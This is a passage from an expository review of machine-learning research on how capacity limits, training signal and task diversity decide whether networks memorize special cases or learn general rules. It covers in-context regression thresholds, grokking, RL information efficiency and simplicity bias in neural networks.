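*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or per million tokens on the longest tasks. The article concludes, as a best guess, that the scarce information in reinforcement learning will produce deep but narrow skills. It cites DeepMind's experience with Atari video games, where training an agent on one game usually made it harder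 for the agent to learn another. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, spreading a limited training budget over many tasks favoured a general procedure. The article's conclusion concerns skills rather than goals, but a shortage of training information still doesn't automatically favour generality.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why so few bits can have such large effects. Most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of texts, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model quickly if the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but it couldn't teach a language from scratch.

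If this is right, the information needed to give a model a goal depends on what it learned in pretraining. Picking one of 10,000 goals the model can already represent takes only about 13 bits, but building a goal out of concepts it lacks could take more bits than the whole run supplies.

### Learning with thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide the most extreme evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Their method can change the network only along a few fixed directions, and training sets how far to move along each. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable numbers, and to 95% with 120.

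Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each come to 208 bits, about a fifth of the number of bits assumed above for a single goal. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance. Both findings suggest that how many bits it takes to describe a new behaviour depends mainly on what the network can already do.

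Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% accuracy with the same 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The researchers hypothesize that a model has to absorb every detail of a worked solution because nothing marks which details matter, whereas a reward identifies the ones that lead to success. If so, a storage limit can bind in supervised training but hardly matter in reward-based training, even for the same model and problems.

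These results cover only mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models improved less, reaching 85% with about 500 trainable numbers. But the basic finding extends to other subjects. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed updates for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the originals' accuracy with updates almost 15,000 times smaller on average.

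Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model with a short update must do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind as on its training problems. For an update of C bits and m training problems, accuracy can drop by at most about

√(C × 0.69 / 2m),

leaving out some smaller terms. With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the drop is at most about 10 percentage points. With 320,000 bits the formula gives no useful guarantee. The reason is easy to see, since 208 bits spread over 7,500 problems is about a thirty-sixth of a bit for each one, far too little to store the answers. Whatever the model learned had to apply to many problems at once.

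In this setting, scarce capacity forces training to find something general, but the guarantee covers only problems like those in training. An update that taught an agent to go to red things could be just as short as one that taught it to go to doors, and both would work on those problems.

The researchers also imposed the limit themselves, while ordinary training can change every parameter. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes simple changes even without such a limit. The *rank* of a change to a layer's parameters is the number of independent directions it involves. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) cites work in which the rank-1 part of the change recovered most of the gain. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports low-rank changes in models that control robots. But a rank-1 change to a large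 layer can still involve thousands of numbers, so these changes may take far more than 208 bits to describe.

Giving an update more capacity does not always help either. In the experiments in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), LoRA performed steadily at low ranks but collapsed at high ones. What a model learns depends on both how many bits an update can hold and which changes training can reach.

### Competition for circuits and training signal

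Defenders of the capacity argument can reply that goals compete for more than storage, because two goals may rely on the same internal circuits, so that improving the network for one makes it worse for the other. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025), Turner, Arumugam and colleagues worked out when limited capacity should have this effect.

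Their simplest example is an agent on a line of squares that can move left or right. If two rewards both lie to its right, the agent can collect them by always moving right, without knowing where it is. If one reward lies on each side, the agent has to change direction, which requires one bit of information. With less, it must settle for one direction. A trade-off therefore arises only when capacity is short and the tasks call for conflicting actions.

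The researchers then calculated the best behaviour at different capacities for an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid. On each trial, a reward appeared in one of two squares. With ample capacity, the agent went straight to the reward. With too little, it specialized in reaching the closer square if there was one, especially if the reward appeared there 70% of the time. When the two squares were equally rewarding, it moved towards each with a probability of one half, which Turner and colleagues call a coverall strategy.

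In this model, general competence needs more capacity than specialization does. Limited capacity favours a general rule only when the tasks share enough structure for one rule to work for all of them, as when both rewards lie to the right. When tasks conflict, limited capacity leads to specialization or to a compromise that does neither task well.

Capacity here means the information an agent retains about its current situation when it chooses an action, so a network could store billions of bits and still have little capacity in this sense. Tracking which of 10,000 goals applies takes at most 14 bits at a time, which should not be difficult for a large network unless the relevant situations are hard to tell apart. Turner and colleagues also calculated the best possible behaviour without training any networks, so their result does not show how much real goals interfere with each other.

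The evidence for competition over training signal is more direct. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with junk text in a ratio of one to seven. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times amid the junk, they stored about three quarters as much as models that had seen each fact only 100 times without it. Repeating the useful facts should not have helped this much if the junk had simply used up the space. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage also reduced the drop in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, without enlarging the network.

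A network can also forget what it has stored. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their random sequences with new ones halfway through training. The models learned the new set faster than they had learned the first, but they forgot the old one. A special-case goal may likewise disappear unless training keeps rewarding it, even if the network once had room for it.

Training therefore provides little information about rare situations. If a situation comes up in one attempt in a million, a run of 5.3 million attempts includes it about five times and supplies at most five bits about what to do there. Five bits can select one of 32 behaviours that the model already has, but they can't specify a new goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe. In such situations the model will mostly act on what it learned elsewhere. That favours goals that apply widely, but the pressure comes from the shortage of examples,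 which would be the same for a network ten times larger.

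## How the number of training tasks decides between memorizing and generalizing

The argument's second premise is that special cases take up a lot of capacity when tasks are diverse. Researchers have tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They choose how many tasks a network trains on, and they can calculate what it would predict if it had stored every task and what it would predict if it had learned the general rule.

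The networks in these experiments do in-context learning, which means they work out a task from examples in the input, without any change to their parameters.

### Stored tasks and a counting rule

Suppose every training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of two urns. In one urn 90% of the balls are red, and in the other 10% are. The network predicts each draw from the ones before it.

A network that has memorized both training urns only has to work out which one the balls are coming from. After a single red ball, the 90% red urn is nine times as likely as the 10% red urn, so the network should give the next ball an 82% probability of being red. A network that has learned to count colours, and starts by treating every mixture as equally likely, should give red a probability of 67%. The network that memorized the urns predicts better on those urns.

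If a new urn is 60% red and 100 draws produce 60 red balls, the network with two stored urns would assign almost all its probability to the 90% urn and predict a 90% chance that the next ball is red. The counting rule would predict the correct 60%.

This is a harder test of the premise than addition would be, because the general rule has a higher training loss here than the memorizing solution. With addition, a table of sums and the rule for adding are equally accurate on the training sums.

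### The threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies the choice between memorizing and generalizing using linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights. An example has eight input numbers and a target, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of training tasks up to about a million.

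The ideal memorizing predictor averages the stored lists of weights, giving more influence to those that better fit the examples so far. The ideal generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that needs no list of tasks. It calculates the weights directly from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor's performance and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks and eventually performed close to ridge regression.

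The researchers then gave the network more sequences from each task. With up to 2^14 tasks (16,384), the extra data helped it memorize. With 2^15 tasks (32,768) or more, the extra data brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call the point between these two numbers the task diversity threshold.

The researchers tested whether limited storage could explain this, since a network without room for every list of weights might store blurred versions of them. They replaced each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than this blurred memorizer, so it had learned something closer to the general method.

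A rough calculation also suggests that the main model had not run out of storage. The usual formula for its architecture gives about 1.6 million parameters, which could hold about 5.7 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. At 8 bits per weight, the tasks at the threshold take up about 1.5 million bits, roughly a quarter of that capacity. But the network also needs parameters to compare the stored tasks with the examples, so limited capacity could still have played some part.

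The evidence on model size is mixed. A smaller model with about 200,000 parameters had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. The main model has about eight times as many parameters and a threshold about eight times as high, as one would expect if capacity set the threshold. Adding layers to the small model or widening its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the network) also raised its threshold, but widening the main model's embeddings had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering once a model is large enough.

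Weight decay reduced the number of training tasks the main model needed to generalize, but it also made the model's predictions worse overall.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Raventós and colleagues found where the change happens but not why. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a balance between how well each solution fits the training data and how complex it is. They treat training as if it were gathering evidence about which predictor to use, and write the odds of memorizing over generalizing as

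η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here η is the natural logarithm of the odds. The memorizing predictor has 50% of the weight when η is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 12% when it is −2. The network's predictions should be the average of the two predictors' outputs, using these weights.

The term γN^(1−α)ΔL measures the evidence for memorizing. ΔL is the average training loss of the generalizing predictor minus that of the memorizing one, so it is positive when memorizing gives a lower loss. An ideal learner would add ΔL to the log-odds for every example it saw. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss usually falls as a power of training time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count N training steps as only γN^(1−α) effective examples, where γ sets the scale and α sets how quickly additional steps add less evidence. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much training gives ten times as much evidence.

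ΔK^β measures the extra complexity of memorizing. K is a predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly, so the researchers estimated it. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added any data it needs, compressed the result with four standard compression programs, and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor needs the whole table of tasks, so its K grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's K stays the same. The exponent β adjusts this file size to reflect how complex the predictor is for a transformer. ΔK^β is the difference between the two predictors' values of K^β, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2.

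Early in training there is little evidence, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As evidence builds up, it can outweigh the extra complexity, and the network starts to memorize. If α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.5 and the complexity term is 80, the switch comes when 0.5 × √N equals 80, at N = 25,600 steps. The switch is quite sudden, with the memorizing predictor's weight rising from about 7% at 24,000 steps to about 90% at 27,000.

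| Complexity term | Loss gap (ΔL) | Steps until the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5 | 25,600 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 6,400 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 102,400 |
| 160 | 0.25 | 409,600 |

Halving the complexity term makes the switch happen in a quarter of the time. The last row shows the effect of quadrupling the number of tasks, assuming this doubles the complexity term, as it roughly would with β = 0.5, and halves the loss gap because there are more tasks to choose between. The switch then takes 16 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues also found in experiments that the time until the switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

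If ΔL is close to zero, the switch may never happen. This matters for goals because a general goal and a kludge can earn the same reward in training. When they do, more training gives no evidence for either, and under the formula the choice between them depends only on their complexity.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings. The first used urns with 8 to 16 types of ball, where the general rule is to count each type and add one to each count. The second was regression, much as in the earlier study. In the third, a classification task, the network sees a series of noisy items with labels, then a noisy version of one of them, and has to supply its label. It can recall the labels of items from training, or it can find the matching item in the input and copy its label, which is the only method that works for new items.

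The researchers trained networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each pairing of setting and network design, they fitted the formula's three numbers, α, β and γ, to 80% of the combinations of task number and training time, then checked its predictions on the rest. They ran 72 such tests, each covering 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in regression, had 92% agreement with the networks in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for the urns. Leaving out any of the three numbers made the fit worse. Without α, for instance, the formula predicted that the networks would memorize much earlier than they did.

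This is a very good fit for so few numbers, but two features of the method make it weaker evidence about simplicity. The estimates of K depend on what is short in Python, and some operations may be much easier for a transformer than others. Also, in three classification tests, the networks memorized small sets of items more readily than the file sizes predicted. Fitting those results well required multiplying the estimated size of the copying program by five, apparently because memorizing a few items was simpler for these networks than learning to copy.

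The exponent β is also a fitted number. A low β might mean that a network has only a weak tendency towards short descriptions or that it learns long lists quickly, and the formula can't distinguish the two. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the course of training exactly instead of fitting it, but for a single attention layer much simpler than a real transformer.

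### Wider networks and longer training

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the network's feedforward layers, which process each position in the input separately, from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks memorized more and continued to memorize at larger numbers of tasks. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which shrank the complexity term. In the example above, a wider network might have a complexity term of 40 instead of 80 and would switch to memorizing after 6,400 steps instead of 25,600.

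This agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found for their small model, and it supports part of the original argument. If complexity is a greater disadvantage in a smaller network, limited capacity does favour general rules. But even the widest networks generalized when they had enough tasks, so the pressure toward general rules weakened as networks grew but did not disappear.

The two groups disagree about what happens after very long training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that when the number of tasks is above the threshold, a network only gets closer to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. When they trained the small model for 2 million steps, four times as long as usual, the threshold didn't move. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that Raventós and colleagues reached this conclusion because they measured only the distance to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues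 also measured the distance to the memorizing predictor. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but they approached the memorizing one faster. On this evidence, a network that seems to have settled on the general rule may be moving slowly towards memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation. They observed the full switch in the urn setting with 256 and 512 tasks, in runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, and the switch came later than the formula predicted. For regression with many tasks, they inferred it from the trend. Their regression runs included at most 4,096 tasks and were much shorter than the longest runs in the earlier study. Their result casts doubt on a permanent threshold, but it doesn't show that a network trained on a million tasks would ever memorize them.

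### Speed and capacity set different thresholds

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a way to settle this by looking inside the networks. Each task is a Markov chain, which produces a sequence of symbols where each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. With ten symbols, a chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. To predict the next symbol, a network can identify which stored table produced the sequence, or it can count what has followed each symbol so far.

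The researchers traced a separate circuit for each method in a two-layer transformer. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what came next. The memorizing circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a short summary that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns it into predictions. When the researchers took the summary from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

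They found two thresholds:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorize without ever learning the full generalizing method.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it generalized first and then, with enough training, memorized.
- Above about 7,000 chains, it appears to generalize indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly each circuit forms. The generalizing circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first receives most of the further training signal, and the other falls behind. Near 94 chains, runs that differed only in their random seed split between those that learned to generalize early and those that still had not after 50,000 steps.

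Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned to generalize or memorize. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold, although the network's architecture stayed the same. Giving a later layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence made memorizing faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. More tasks therefore make memorizing take longer, which can lead the network to learn a general rule even when it has ample capacity to memorize every task.

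The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. The time between learning to generalize and starting to memorize grew so steeply with the number of chains that the researchers expect it to become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks eventually memorized, put the limit at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten. Producing the right predictions for so many chains seems to be more difficult than telling them apart.

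These two thresholds can explain much of the earlier disagreement. A network between them will generalize for a long time and then memorize, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed, while one above both will keep generalizing, as Raventós and colleagues reported. Nobody has located the upper threshold for the regression tasks. The two thresholds imply that limited capacity mostly affects whether a network keeps a general rule, while how soon it learns the rule depends more on speed.

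### The spread of tasks

Task diversity also includes how different the tasks are from each other. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied this separately from the number of tasks. In their regression problems, each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, like a point on a globe. They trained networks only on tasks within a certain angle of the north pole and tested them on tasks from the whole globe.

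When the training tasks extended less than about 120° from the pole, networks did well on new tasks from that region but badly on tasks far outside it. When the training tasks extended further, networks did well over the whole globe, including the area around the south pole, where they had seen no tasks. With noisy targets, the change came at about 135°. The change came at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten, even though a 120° region covers 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The angle between tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of possible tasks that training covers.

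The researchers also trained 480 networks on different combinations of angle and number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them. Networks trained on many similar tasks learned a rule that worked for new tasks of the same kind. Only networks trained on many widely spread tasks learned a rule that worked everywhere. Training on many tasks can therefore produce a rule that is general only within a narrow range, and tests within that range can't distinguish it from a fully general rule.

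When a network had only a few examples, a rule specialized for one region predicted better there than ordinary least squares, the standard general method. Training only on a narrow range of tasks therefore favors a specialized rule, even when the network isn't storing individual tasks.

Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at about 120°, so depth made no difference to the angle. Making a network smaller may therefore do little to widen the range over which its rules apply, although this experiment varied only the number of layers.

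Adding training tasks can even make a model perform worse on test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a simplified attention model when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others. If the test tasks lay mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little, the error could rise as the number of training tasks grew. A likely reason is that more tasks of the same kind teach the model to rely more heavily on patterns that the test tasks don't share. The paper's measure of mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted which test tasks would be hardest for an ordinary two-layer transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

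When there were few training tasks, the formula gave a lower error if those tasks were concentrated in fewer directions than the test tasks. This advantage faded as the number of training tasks increased. Varied training tasks therefore help only when there are enough of them.

### Larger networks generalize better in games

Reinforcement learning in video games gives similar results for the number of tasks but apparently opposite results for network size. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Deeper networks did better on new levels, as did networks trained with a penalty on large parameters, which has much the same effect as weight decay.

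*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to 16 games with automatically generated levels. In some games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Wider networks learned faster and scored higher on new levels. If wider transformers memorize more regression tasks, why don't agents with wider networks memorize more levels and generalize worse?

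Part of the answer is that the general rule is much harder to learn in a game. Ridge regression and counting are short procedures that even a small transformer can carry out. An agent in CoinRun has to recognize platforms and enemies from pixels and time its jumps, and a small network may not do this well on any level. The general rule can also be too hard for a small model in regression. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of hidden weights to 32, they used a larger model so that it could match ridge regression. More capacity can help a network generalize if the general rule didn't fit before, as in the earlier example of the network that was too small for a maze-solving program.

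The general rule may also score better in training than memorizing does. In regression, storing the tasks always reduces the training loss, so a larger network can benefit from doing it. But in many of the 16 games, once the number of levels passed a certain point, adding more improved the agents' scores on the training levels. The varied levels probably taught the agents skills they could use on every level, because if they were only storing levels, a longer list should have been harder to learn.

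Under the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, greater width could then have the opposite effect. Suppose a few stored routes are simpler for the network than the general skill, but the skill scores better in training. Both terms in the formula change sign. With a loss gap of −0.5 and a complexity term of −80, the network starts by memorizing and switches to the general skill after 25,600 steps. If a wider network halves the complexity term, it switches after 6,400 steps. The wider network generalizes sooner because of the same weaker penalty on complexity that made it memorize sooner in regression.

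This explanation is untested for games, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to urn, regression and classification tasks. The game experiments also stopped after a fixed amount of training, so they could have missed a later shift towards memorizing. Testing the explanation on games would be difficult, because no one can write down the ideal memorizing and generalizing players of CoinRun as they can for an urn.

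## Why networks with room to memorize still learn simple rules

Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain experiments that how soon a network learned the general rule depended more on speed than on capacity. In other experiments, networks learned general rules even though they had room to store their training data hundreds of times over. These networks don't need a general rule to save space, so something else about training must favour it.

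### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

Much of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 12,769 sums of two numbers from 0 to 112, so researchers can train a small network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In 2021, Power and colleagues found that a network could get all its training examples right while doing badly on examples it hadn't trained on, and then, after much more training, get those right too. This delayed rise in test accuracy is called grokking. Limited capacity cannot explain it, because the network already had enough room to fit every training example.

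*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to a difference in efficiency between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers. One circuit memorizes the training sums and the other computes the rule. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with a small parameter norm, a measure of the parameters' overall size. Even when every answer is right, the loss continues to fall as the network becomes more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay discourages large parameters by penalizing the square of the norm. Once both circuits exist, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

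Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, memorizing 1,000 sums takes a norm of 20, memorizing 4,000 takes 40, and computing the rule always takes 30. The penalties are proportional to the squares of these norms, which are 400, 1,600 and 900. The rule therefore has a larger penalty than memorizing 1,000 sums but a smaller one than memorizing 4,000. Grokking happens if the rule has the smaller penalty but the network learns it more slowly than it memorizes the sums.

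Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm of one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so many sums that almost all of their output came from the general circuit. For a given level of confidence, the norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks but stayed the same in the generalizing ones.

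The theory implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. It predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough subset of the same sums. In the experiments, accuracy on the other sums dropped from near perfect to near zero, a loss the researchers call ungrokking. The theory also predicted that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

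Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected the dataset size at which ungrokking began. If weight decay worked like a limit on storage, strengthening it should have led networks to keep the rule with fewer examples. The researchers' explanation is that which circuit a network uses depends on how heavily weight decay penalizes one relative to the other, and this stays the same when the penalty on both becomes stricter.

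In modular addition, a preference for small parameter values and a preference for short descriptions both lead to the general rule once there are enough examples. The two preferences may lead to different solutions on other tasks, so Ivan Vendrov's objection that weight decay rewards only small values still applies.

Networks can also grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also note that their account requires a clear gap between an efficient circuit that is learned slowly and an inefficient one that is learned quickly. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned.

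### Memorizing can be slow even when there is room

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye varied the available storage directly by training two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. For example, 1 divided by 3 is 5 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

There are 12,656 possible divisions for the prime 113, and the networks trained on half of them. Each answer is one of 115 symbols and takes about 6.85 bits to store, so the 6,328 training answers take about 43,300 bits. The researchers measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,200 parameters could store all the training answers.

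As the networks grew, their behaviour went through three regimes:

- The smallest networks did badly on both training and new divisions.
- Larger networks became accurate on both at about the same time, with no delay.
- Still larger networks memorized the training divisions first and grokked later.

Networks well above 55,200 parameters still generalized at once, though grokking should begin at around that size if networks memorized whenever they had room. By about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs memorized first.

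Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a network memorizes with how quickly it generalizes. They measured how many epochs, or passes through the training data, a network needed to memorize the same amount of random data and to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems. The table gives their memorization times for the prime 113, from two runs at each size. The generalization times come from a formula they fitted to many runs.

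| Parameters | Share of capacity the data would fill | Epochs to memorize random data | Epochs to generalize (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 56% | more than 30,000 | about 270 |
| 114,000 | 49% | 10,400 and 11,700 | about 230 |
| 146,000 | 38% | 814 on average | about 175 |
| 1,540,000 | 4% | 17 on average | outside the formula's range |

The smallest network in the table had room for almost twice the data, but it failed to memorize random data of that size in 30,000 epochs. Based on these figures, it would have learned the rule more than 100 times faster.

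Capacity still matters because it affects how fast a network memorizes. Across all the datasets, memorization time rose exponentially with the share of capacity that the data would fill, and depended on almost nothing else. According to another of the researchers' formulas, filling half the capacity takes about 3,100 epochs, while filling a quarter takes about 190. Doubling a network's size can therefore make memorizing 16 times faster, but it only roughly halves the time needed to generalize. So limited capacity can slow memorization enough to favour a general rule long before the network is full.

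The network size at which the two times cross predicted well where grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes. It also improved on predictions based on storage alone. But grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than the crossing size. The table shows the same mismatch at 146,000 parameters, where memorizing random data took over four times as long as the formula gives for generalizing, yet every run on real divisions memorized first. One possible reason is that learning part of the rule helps a network fit real divisions but not random data.

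Nearly all the networks ended up with the rule, whether or not they memorized first. Song and Ye classified 17,360 runs on primes from 97 to 199. Only one run ended with a network that had fit its training divisions but had not reached 98% accuracy on new ones. The largest networks had about 32 million parameters, enough to store the training data for the prime 113 nearly 600 times. Most runs used strong weight decay, but some networks without it also grokked. Training stopped once a network was accurate on both training and new divisions, so we can't tell from these runs whether it would have kept the rule.

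The formulas also implied that for primes above about 168, no size of network would memorize first in every run. The researchers found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tested at 193, 197 or 199. So with enough data, even a network with ample room to memorize may learn the rule first.

All of this evidence comes from tiny transformers trained on one family of tasks. Division, addition and multiplication produced similar patterns, but the tests with deeper networks were inconclusive. Division also has an exact rule that fits every training example, so memorizing doesn't have the advantage in training loss that it had in regression.

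### Random networks favour simple functions

The speed of learning doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a simple rule among the huge number of functions that fit the data. One possible explanation is that many more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from each parameter setting to the function it computes. If someone chooses a network's parameters at random, each function f has some probability P(f) of being the result. This is its prior probability, before any training. They argue that it obeys the bound

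P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b are constants for a given kind of network. If a is 1, every further bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

Random computer programs give some intuition for this. If a computer reads random bits as a program, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20, and a particular 60-bit program with probability 2^−60, which is about a trillion times smaller. A network's parameters are not program code, but many settings of them can likewise compute the same simple function.

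The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable. The theory behind it gives the form that any bias would take, but doesn't prove that a given network is biased. Only experiments can show how strong the bias is.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured networks' bias toward simple rules, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 such functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit each training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test.

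The networks did much better when the target function was simple. The number of functions with a description of K bits grows as 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. But the probability that a random network of the usual kind computes a particular one of these functions falls as about 2^−K. The two effects cancel out, so the function a random network computes is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

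This balance is enough to favor a simple rule. Suppose the correct rule takes 20 bits, giving it a prior probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. A function unrelated to the rule matches all 64 training answers with probability 2^−64, so all such functions together keep only about 2^−64 of the probability. The rule is then 2^44 (about 18 trillion) times as probable as all of them combined, and the calculation doesn't involve the number of parameters. Functions that differ from the rule on only a few inputs are harder to rule out, which is one reason trained networks still make mistakes.

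A somewhat weaker bias toward simple functions can fail badly. If the probability of each function fell as 2^−0.8K, a random network would be about 65,000 times as likely to compute some 100-bit function as some 20-bit function, because there are so many more 100-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh as the activation function (the simple operation a network applies to each unit's output) and starting with much larger random parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the networks generalized much worse on simple targets. Networks with strong and weak bias both did badly on very complex targets.

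### An artificial limit on complexity

Mingard and colleagues also tested whether limiting complexity would help. They discarded every solution above a chosen complexity and varied that limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. They made the fewest errors on new inputs when the limit matched the target's complexity.

As the limit rose further and allowed more complex functions, a learner with no bias made steadily more errors. The strongly biased network's error rate hardly changed, because it rarely learned those functions.

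In this setting, a complexity limit and a simplicity bias can have the same effect, and a learner that has the bias gains little from the limit. If large networks have a similarly strong bias, training could favor the simpler solution even when capacity is plentiful. The limit also has to be close to the target's complexity to help much, and designers usually don't know that complexity.

These results describe random parameters, whereas real training uses gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues found that the two produce similar functions in their small system. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko found a larger difference. They estimated how accurately a typical network with random parameters classifies new images, given that it fits all its training images. Every parameter was either +1 or −1. The table shows results for a network with about 76,000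 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Training images | Random parameters that fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The labels of 600 images of digits take about 2,000 bits, so a network with 76,000 binary parameters should have room to memorize them. But a typical parameter setting that fits them also classifies three quarters of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the tendency to generalize must therefore come from the architecture. Gradient descent adds to it, especially when data are scarce. Its advantage over typical settings shrank with more data in most of the other networks and in a second dataset of clothing images, though not in every case.

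### Double descent in large networks

The traditional view is that a network should have just enough capacity for its task. A smaller network misses real patterns, and a larger one also fits noise in the training data. Test error should therefore fall and then rise as capacity grows.

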